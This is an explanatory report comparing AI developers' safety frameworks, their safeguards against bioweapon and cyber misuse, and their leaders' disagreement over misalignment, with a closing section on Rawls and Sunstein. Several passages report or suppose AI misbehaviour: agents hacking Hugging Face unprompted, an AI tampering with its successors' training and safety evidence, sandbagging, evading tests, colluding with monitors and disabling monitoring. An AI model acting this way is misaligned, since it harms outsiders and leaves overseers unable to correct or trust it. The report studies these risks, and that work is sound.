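# Common Misuse Safeguards Among AI Developers Who Disagree About Misalignment

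## Misuse, misalignment and the developers' safety frameworks

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of the work concerns general-purpose systems, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build the most capable of these systems. They hold similar views on the danger that people will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons or to attack computer networks, but they disagree sharply about the danger that AI systems might act against human intentions and escape control.

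Eight of the companies are American or American-owned. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and develops Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. Microsoft sells other developers' models through its cloud service and trains some of its own, and Amazon does much the same. Nvidia designs the chips on which most of the others train their models, and also publishes its own. The main Chinese laboratories are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, the online retailer, which makes the Qwen models; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models.

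The Chinese laboratories have released the weights of many of their models, as Meta did with Llama. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Users can therefore remove the developer's filters, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or take the model back.

### Who does the harm

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a man with a biology degree who wants to spread a disease might use a chatbot's answers to get past laboratory steps he had failed at. He is the wrongdoer, and the chatbot has answered questions, as it was built to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped prepare, cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that malicious actors and groups associated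 with states already use AI tools in cyber operations.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend. During testing by OpenAI in 2026, one of the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the case drew attention to how advanced models can break rules while pursuing the goals that people assign them. The wrongdoer is harder to name in this case because no human criminal carried out the break-in and the law does not hold software guilty. Responsibility falls on the company that built the agent and failed to contain it.

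Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The clearest example is a hypothetical one from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). AI systems already do a good deal of work inside AI companies, and one of them might have the opportunity to manipulate both how its successors are trained and the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Staff could then go on approving new versions based on tampered results, until they had no good reason to trust any version. This could happen even if the staff did nothing worse than rely on the system too much.

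Misalignment describes a system's behaviour, and loss of control describes people's situation. Either can occur without the other. OpenAI's agent misbehaved badly, but OpenAI could still stop its own work and paused part of its training for two weeks. Conversely, an employee who secretly trained a model to sabotage the company would be committing misuse, and the result might be a loss of control. Anthropic's scenario allows for this by covering systems that someone directs towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently".

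Most writers nonetheless keep the subjects apart. Bengio and colleagues classify biological, chemical and cyber risks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The remedies differ as well. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and how they test them. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A filter that blocks questions about weapons does not protect against a model that acts harmfully without being asked. A perfectly obedient model is still dangerous if a terrorist uses it, because it will do what the terrorist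 asks.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic issued the first policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. The frameworks began as voluntary, but some legislators have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

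The safety frameworks vary, but their components come in roughly the same order. OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra in 2026 illustrates most of them.

The company starts with a threat model, an account of who could do serious harm with an AI system and how. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI does this for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

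It then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger protection. OpenAI has two levels in each area. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" if it would open up a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

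Many of the thresholds for weapons depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. One way to measure it is to give novices a difficult task, with half using the model and half using ordinary resources. In a hypothetical study where 10% succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a threefold gain. The result depends heavily on the baseline. METR's excerpts show that OpenAI measures biological and chemical uplift against the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. The same model might offer no uplift over a rival's chatbot released the month before.

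When testing a model, evaluators have to draw out everything it can do, because a less thorough test understates the danger. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to do this. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it confirmed on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

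Tests do not always settle whether a model has a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) said its staff judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. The staff added that ruling out this ability with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than they would like.

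When a model crosses a threshold, or may have, the developer must protect it more strongly. A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops people from getting dangerous help from a model, such as a filter on its answers, an identity check or account monitoring. All twelve frameworks on METR's list include safeguards on deployed models. Eleven also cover securing the model's weights, since a thief who copies them can run the model without an account the developer could monitor. Safeguards against misaligned systems are different. Anthropic's include limits on what AI systems may do inside the company, code review, monitoring of the systems' behaviour, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive.

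Blocking every dangerous request would also block people who have good reasons to make one. A security engineer who wants to repair a flaw needs much the same help as an attacker who wants to exploit it. The usual compromise is trusted access, in which the developer gives a model's most dangerous abilities only to vetted users. In 2024, Anthropic outlined a scheme that would judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity.

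The last step is deciding whether to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough. They answer to a board, and outside experts must review the assessment in some circumstances, but the company itself writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result.

Developers can pause work long before a model is ready for customers. OpenAI kept many research projects involving Astra paused until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic later postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei said no security incident caused the delay, and that the company had simply raised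 the standard it wanted to meet before starting.

Companies have also reserved the right to consider their rivals at this step. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Anthropic moved in the same direction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with two lists, one of measures it will take regardless of what others do and one of measures it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay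 a sufficiently capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

### The frameworks now in use

METR's December 2025 list is the broadest comparison of the developers' safety frameworks, but companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026, so the list may also be out of date for the other developers.

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date |
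|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | In force from July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | Updated April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No number given | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No number given | On METR's list, December 2025 |
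| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No number given | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No number given | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No number given | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | None on METR's list | | December 2025 |

OpenAI's entry needs two qualifications. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, parts of which date back to 2023, though it was still rating models "Critical" in November. OpenAI (2026) also introduced a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both its legal compliance and the internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.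 The second document has a heading for loss of control, which is not one of the three areas the Preparedness Framework tracks.

The missing Chinese entries mean only that METR had found no published framework from those laboratories by that date. The laboratories may have internal rules, but outsiders would find it hard to compare unpublished rules with those of other companies, and even harder to hold a company to them.

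### The question

The twelve frameworks overlap most on weapons and cyberattacks. Their treatment of misaligned systems ranges from a separate category in Google DeepMind's framework to no coverage in Meta's, which addresses only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. This pattern suggests that the companies could adopt a common minimum standard for preventing misuse, which any of them could exceed, while continuing to disagree about loss of control.

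Whether developers who disagree about misalignment can adopt common misuse safeguards depends on questions their frameworks leave open. Companies that define uplift differently would have to agree on one threshold, or on tests that each would accept from the others. Developers of open-weight models would need a way to meet a standard that assumes they can monitor their users. A company that expects to lose control of its systems would have to be willing to sign a document that doesn't address that risk.

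The standards might stop attacks that would otherwise have happened, or they might only write down what the largest companies were already doing. They might also make a later agreement on misaligned systems easier to reach, or they might persuade governments that the companies had already dealt with the danger from AI.

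## What developers believe about misuse and about misalignment

METR's table of the threats that each of the twelve safety frameworks covers suggests that the companies agree about misuse and disagree about misalignment. But a company can leave a danger out of its framework for reasons that have little to do with whether it believes in the danger, and some companies have rewritten their frameworks since METR made the table. Their leaders' published arguments about misalignment give a better idea of where they differ.

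### What the twelve frameworks cover

Four of the twelve companies are less well known than the rest. Magic is an American start-up that builds models for writing code. Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models to businesses. Naver is a South Korean internet company, and G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi.

The table below condenses METR's and adds a few details from the excerpts that METR printed with it.

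| Developer | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | As research topics only |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only models that copy themselves |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Under investigation, no threshold | Yes | No |
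| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta (2025 version) | Yes | Yes | No | No (added in 2026) |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | Malware only | No | No |

Eleven companies list biological or chemical weapons. Ten list cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's concern about malware counts. Three list misalignment or loss of control.

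The column for automated AI research makes that last number less certain. Six companies track this ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes alongside the frameworks, lists it under loss of control, together with deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. If it is counted that way, eight of the twelve companies cover loss of control in some form, and only Meta, Nvidia, G42 and Cohere leave it out.

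Not all of the companies' own reasons fit that reading, though. Google DeepMind describes the category as the risk that someone misuses a model that can speed up AI progress. Amazon worries that automated research would hasten the arrival of models that help with weapons and hacking. Both concerns are about what people will do with faster progress, and someone can share them without believing that an AI system would ever act against its developer.

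### Why a missing category is weak evidence

The table wrongly makes Anthropic look less concerned about misalignment than Naver, because version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but no category for misalignment. Anthropic's chief executive has spent much of 2026 warning about loss of control, and the company's later policy includes the scenario, described earlier, of an AI system tampering with the training of its successors.

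OpenAI explained why it left some dangers out of the three areas it tracks. It keeps a separate list of "research categories", dangers that it thinks need work now but cannot yet measure rigorously, or that do no direct harm but might weaken its other safeguards. The list includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. It also includes undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving staff, colluding with the models that monitor it, or planting weaknesses in the code meant to restrain it. A company's main categories depend heavily on what it thinks it can test. Since nuclear and radiological weapons are on the same list, it would be rash to infer from the list that OpenAI doubts whether models could deceive people.

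The opposite error is also possible, because a company can list loss of control as a risk and do little about it. xAI names it as one of two major categories of risk. It tests for it with a benchmark called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when pressed to lie. xAI's condition for releasing a model, as quoted by METR, is a dishonesty rate below one in two, so a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass. For biology and chemistry, xAI requires the model to answer fewer than one in 20 of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The company also measures flattery and plans further thresholds, but neither MASK nor the flattery test shows whether a model would resist being shut down or conceal what it can do.

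Google DeepMind addresses the danger more directly by looking for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. At the first of its two levels, a model understands its own situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that Google DeepMind can no longer rule out the model undermining human control. At the second, Google DeepMind cannot rule this out even when people monitor the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind calls the approach exploratory and both levels illustrative.

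The biggest change since METR's table is at Meta. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) announced a new framework with a section on loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a demanding definition, under which humans must lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and must have no feasible way to regain it.

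Meta lists ways people could lose their means of control, rather than the disasters that might follow, because it thinks many of those disasters may not be foreseeable. People might lose the ability to judge a model's safety before release, because AI research advances faster than the company's testing or because the model behaves differently in tests. Or they might lose the ability to monitor a model in operation, because it disables the monitoring or learns to behave well only where someone is watching. In a footnote, Meta says it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once an AI system stopped performing as intended.

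Meta includes a danger such as loss of control in its framework only if it can trace a plausible path to a catastrophe that would be immediate or irreversible and that nobody could cause today without general-purpose AI. So far, it has not found that its own models pose this danger. In April, it concluded that its Muse Spark model lacked the necessary autonomy, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the remaining risk acceptable in all three areas. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), a newer model reached the "high risk" threshold for misuse before the company applied its safeguards, but stayed at "moderate or lower" for loss of control.

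Since Meta's revision, four companies name misalignment or loss of control, up from three. Meta's section on the subject is now fuller than Anthropic's was in December 2025, although Meta's chief executive is among the best-known opponents of the alarm that Anthropic's chief executive has raised.

### The evidence on biological weapons

Companies act on their concern about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. OpenAI had described models like its deep research tool, without their safeguards, as "on the cusp" of giving novices that kind of help. The companies added the safeguards as a precaution and had not shown that their models gave novices meaningful help.

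In the best direct test so far, released in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is very weak evidence, and the trial was too small to provide much more. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A later analysis that pooled the separate tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the novices' chance of success by about a quarter or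 more than doubling it. Models have also improved since then, so even a precise result would describe an earlier generation.

Anthropic's own trials with experts pointed to a larger effect, with uplift of 1.82 times in one comparison and 1.97 times in another, although the samples were small. If the pattern held up, it would suggest that AI is more useful to people who already know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most companies set their lowest threshold around a different danger, that AI could help someone with basic training make a weapon they could not have made alone. There are far fewer experts than novices, but experts start much closer to being able to make a weapon.

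Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to quantify the companies' concerns. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success would cause, then compare the result with and without AI. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit.

The expected death toll depends heavily on the missing numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to release a deadly disease, each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a success would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI raised the chance of success by the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the toll would rise to 1,400. At the ends of their interval, it would be 740 or 2,620. Nobody knows any of the starting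 figures to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold change in any of them would change the toll far more than the uplift does.

The companies still have reason to be careful, because blocking too little could lead to a great many deaths, while blocking too much would frustrate some biologists. But their agreement is about how to act while the facts are unknown. A company could leave it without contradicting itself if better trials kept finding little uplift, or if it decided that the safeguards were hindering legitimate researchers too much.

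### The evidence on cyberattacks

There is better evidence that people misuse AI for hacking, since AI companies have already caught attackers using their tools. It is still unclear whether AI makes attacks more damaging overall, because defenders use it too.

Anthropic raised this doubt in version 2.2 of its own policy, which listed cyber operations as something to investigate but set no threshold. One reason it gave was that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary if defenders could use similar capabilities. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, and continued to evaluate models for hacking ability without a commitment in the policy to act on the results. That reduces the number of companies listing cyberattacks from ten to nine. Amodei names hacking among the main risks of AI, but the company was evidently less sure what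 to promise about it.

xAI wrote in its framework that it relied on its basic refusal policy because outside tests had found its models less capable at hacking than a human professional. The companies also define cyber harm differently. Meta includes large-scale fraud, such as scams in which automated accounts befriend victims before taking their money, whereas OpenAI's thresholds concern breaking into systems.

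It is hard to measure how much harm AI adds because nobody is sure how much there was before. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. If AI increased the worldwide total by 5%, the extra $25 billion would exceed all the losses reported to the FBI that year, but it would be too small to detect given such a wide interval.

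In his November essay, Amodei wrote that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. OpenAI's researchers, for example, found 81 Firefox flaws with GPT-6 Cyber. But finding a flaw protects people only after the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix, and an attacker with the same model can exploit the flaw until then. A company that expects defenders to act faster than attackers will want to give strong hacking tools to more people, while one that expects attackers to be faster will want to keep them from almost everyone. Two companies can therefore both list "cyber" in their frameworks and want quite different rules.

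### What the companies' leaders say about misalignment

Amodei has written more about misalignment than any other chief executive. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), he warned against "doomerism", meaning the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more generally, quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He thought that some of the least sensible people had gained the most attention in 2023 and 2024, and that they had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He still took the danger seriously. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he discussed the possibility that AI systems would "go rogue" before he discussed people misusing them.

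By September, Amodei (2026) wanted the industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, so its abilities might grow faster than people's understanding of it. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

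He also explained why a pause had made little sense to him in 2023. Models then could not deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show these behaviours, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He was not asking companies to stop training models.

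His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

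Three rivals supported him within days. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Das (2026) reported in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed working through but the "direction is correct". Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk's reply is particularly hard to interpret alongside a framework that would pass a model that lies almost half the time.

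In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that he was surprised by how much "doom" there was in the way AI developers talked. He did not understand why anyone who believed that AI would take most people's jobs would rush to build it. He was more worried that fear of AI would be used to argue for leaving it in a few hands. In his view, safety comes from a balance of power, with very capable AI spread widely among individuals.

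Zuckerberg replied to Amodei's proposal on September 15, without naming him. Thomas, reporting for Reuters, quotes his central claim that trust and alignment are becoming "the most important capabilities that will differentiate agents and models". He argued that a laboratory that neglected alignment would fall behind its competitors, and that one whose models caused harm would face significant liability. The full post by Zuckerberg (2026) lists steps any company could take by itself, such as hiring independent evaluators, which he called best practice, and spending most of its computing power on serving users. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he contrasted that use of computing power with racing towards AI that improves itself. He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without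 first calling on everyone else to do the same.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, expressed a similar view at a conference on the same day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that Huang wanted companies to pause if they noticed that their product was unsafe, and otherwise to "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

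Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is the only person discussed here who comes close to denying the danger of misalignment. He doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence and has long dismissed the idea that they threaten humanity. He expects engineers to make later systems safe in the ordinary way, by building in objectives and limits and improving the design as they go. Zuckerberg and Huang, by contrast, accept that a model can be misaligned and that the developer must fix it.

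Without published frameworks, it is harder to tell what the Chinese companies believe. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk management framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework covers loss of control as well as cyber and biological misuse. Concern about loss of control is therefore not purely Western, though the institute's framework does not commit the companies.

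All of these leaders have a commercial interest in what they say. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution may help it. Nvidia sells chips that companies would need less urgently in a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations, according to Thomas. But Yank-Jacobs (2026) argues in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Altman and Amodei at least have a record of worrying about runaway AI that goes back to the 2010s, while Zuckerberg spent that decade making social media more addictive. These are reasons to judge the arguments on their merits, and to give more weight to what the companies have done at some commercial cost.

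### Whether competition makes AI systems safer

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree mostly about how competition affects alignment. Zuckerberg treats alignment as a quality of the product, and expects companies to make their agents obedient because people won't want an agent that is "misaligned with them" and doesn't do what they ask. Amodei sees misalignment as a danger that competition makes worse, because a company that stops to fix it may lose ground to one that doesn't.

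Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that customers can see. If a shopping agent buys the wrong things or ignores a spending limit, its user will switch to another. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose the agents that attacked it. An agent might also serve its user well while harming strangers, and that user would have no reason to complain.

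Liability is supposed to cover those cases, since a company that harms outsiders can expect them to sue. But courts base damages on the harm done, and Amodei notes that the Hugging Face attack caused minimal economic damage. He worries that the next swarm will be more capable. A company that expects to pay little for a near miss has little reason to treat it as a warning, and many companies could not pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

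Meta's framework raises another difficulty for its chief executive's position. Meta expects weapons and hacking risks to arise mainly when outsiders abuse a released model, but it thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company. Customers cannot reject a model that is used only internally. The framework also recognizes that a model may behave well in tests and differently afterwards, and such a model might satisfy customers for a long time.

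Amodei's position has weaknesses too. Coordination among the leading companies would require governments to relax competition law and could let a few firms decide how fast everyone else may develop AI. Zuckerberg's objection to concentrated power applies here. People who think misalignment is unlikely to be catastrophic will reasonably fear a cartel more than misalignment, while those who think catastrophe is likely will worry that spreading powerful systems widely also multiplies the places where one could go wrong.

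Amodei thinks competition can also do good, and he has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. His November essay gives hiring as an example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such conversations those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Zuckerberg says something similar about customers. Amodei calls the effect very strong, but he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he no longer trusts the good effect to be enough at the speed AI is now moving.

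The companies' actions give some support to both Zuckerberg and Amodei. Meta delayed Muse and Anthropic postponed training its next model without waiting for an agreement, as Zuckerberg says companies can. But Anthropic also gave up its unconditional promise to pause, and OpenAI reserved the right to match a rival's riskier release, both citing competition. These two changes could apply to dangerous misuse as well as to misalignment, so the disagreement over competition concerns both. If Amodei is right about competition, a company that spends money on blocking weapons questions is also at a disadvantage against one that does not.

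The leaders nevertheless have more in common on misalignment than their public quarrel suggests. Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg all favour independent evaluators, for example, though they differ over how much access to give them. Amodei wants evaluators permanently on site, checking how the company trains its models, while Zuckerberg says only that Meta already uses them in several areas. Even Amodei would begin with misuse when the parties trust each other least. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, his proposals for an agreement with China rise through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause in AI development.

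## Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about fundamental questions often live under the same rules. Catholics and Protestants live together in the same countries, and judges with opposed philosophies decide cases together. Political and legal theorists have distinguished several ways this can happen. Their distinctions help predict whether an agreement among AI developers would survive a change in the law or the market.

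### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can hold together when its citizens believe in incompatible religions and philosophies. He expected these differences to last because he thought only an oppressive state could bring everyone to a single doctrine.

John Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles that each of them endorses for their own moral reasons. They share a conception of justice for society's main institutions, including basic rights that take priority over other aims, but leave open most other questions, such as whether God exists and what makes a life worth living. Rawls imagines three views that all support toleration. The first is a religious faith that teaches it. The second is the philosophy of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill,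 who based their defences of freedom on autonomy and individuality. The third has no overarching doctrine and holds only that the political values at stake normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. The consensus would weaken if people gave up the beliefs that led them to it.

A modus vivendi is a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of interests behind it. Rawls's example is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Sensible negotiators write the terms so that neither state would gain by breaking them. Each then complies out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. The states agree only on the terms, and either will pursue its aims at the other's expense once conditions allow.

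An overlapping consensus and a modus vivendi can look identical from outside. Rawls distinguishes them by asking what each party would do if it became dominant. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to the principle, because their reasons for it do not depend on their strength. In the sixteenth century, however, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so any toleration between them was a modus vivendi that either side would have abandoned once it became dominant.

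Rawls adds that agreement on principles is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to judge evidence. Developers already have this problem, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure biological uplift against different baselines. Both could promise to restrict any model that gives significant uplift, test the same model, and reach opposite conclusions.

Rawls developed the idea in a 1993 book. In its expanded edition, *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005), he says the members of a well-ordered society need only share a political conception of justice, and no longer describes them as sharing basic moral beliefs. He was writing about citizens and their institutions, so companies fit his categories imperfectly. A company's staff may have moral convictions that its shareholders don't share, and both can change within a few years. His question about dominance still applies well to companies.

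### Incompletely theorized agreements

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for an agreement on a rule or outcome among people who do not agree on the theory behind it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes, including judges, settle on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and say no more than they need to decide the case.

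Suppose two judges rule that the police needed a warrant to search a man's phone, because earlier courts had required one to search a desk. One judge believes that privacy is a natural right, and the other thinks that warrants simply make the police more careful. They agree on the ruling and the comparison with the desk without settling what privacy is for. Their agreement may break down when the comparison doesn't settle a case, such as a search of data that the man gave to a phone company, and their deeper views support different rulings.

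Rawls looked for agreement on principles, whereas Sunstein emphasizes agreement on particulars. When people disagree about an abstraction, he says, they move to something more specific. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also discusses people who agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein thinks people need abstract agreements to write a constitution and particular ones to live under it.

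AI developers could agree on a general principle or on specific rules. Almost any company would sign a statement that AI should not help terrorists make weapons. Companies would find it much harder to agree on a list of laboratory techniques that no model may explain to an unvetted user, but outsiders could check whether a company was following it.

Sunstein's term describes how much of their reasoning the parties to an agreement share, while Rawls's terms describe why they keep to it. An incompletely theorized agreement could therefore rest on moral conviction, self-interest or both.

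### Three developers with one filter

Three hypothetical AI companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, adopt the same weapons filter for different reasons. It blocks requests for help with growing or spreading dangerous pathogens. Alder's leaders fear mass death, Birch fears lawsuits from the victims of an attack, and Cedar's customers, mostly hospitals and banks, refuse to buy a model without such a filter.

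This is an incompletely theorized agreement, because the companies share a rule but not an account of why it matters. It isn't an overlapping consensus, because only Alder supports the filter on moral grounds. The table shows what each company would probably do if circumstances changed.

| Change | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company comes to dominate the market | Keeps the filter | Keeps it while courts can punish an omission, and may lobby for a weaker law | May drop it, since customers have nowhere else to go |
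| Legislators limit what victims can claim | Keeps the filter | Drops it if it costs more than the remaining risk | Keeps it while customers insist |
| A rival drops the filter | Keeps it at first, though it now prevents less harm | Keeps it while the law stands | Depends on whether its customers prefer the rival |

Birch could quickly change its mind, as some invented figures show. Suppose the filter costs $20 million a year in computing and lost sales, and that without it there would be a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that leaves Birch owing $50 billion. The filter then saves an expected $50 million a year, so Birch keeps it. If legislators cap damages at $5 billion, the expected saving falls to $5 million and the filter no longer pays for itself, even though the danger to the public is the same.

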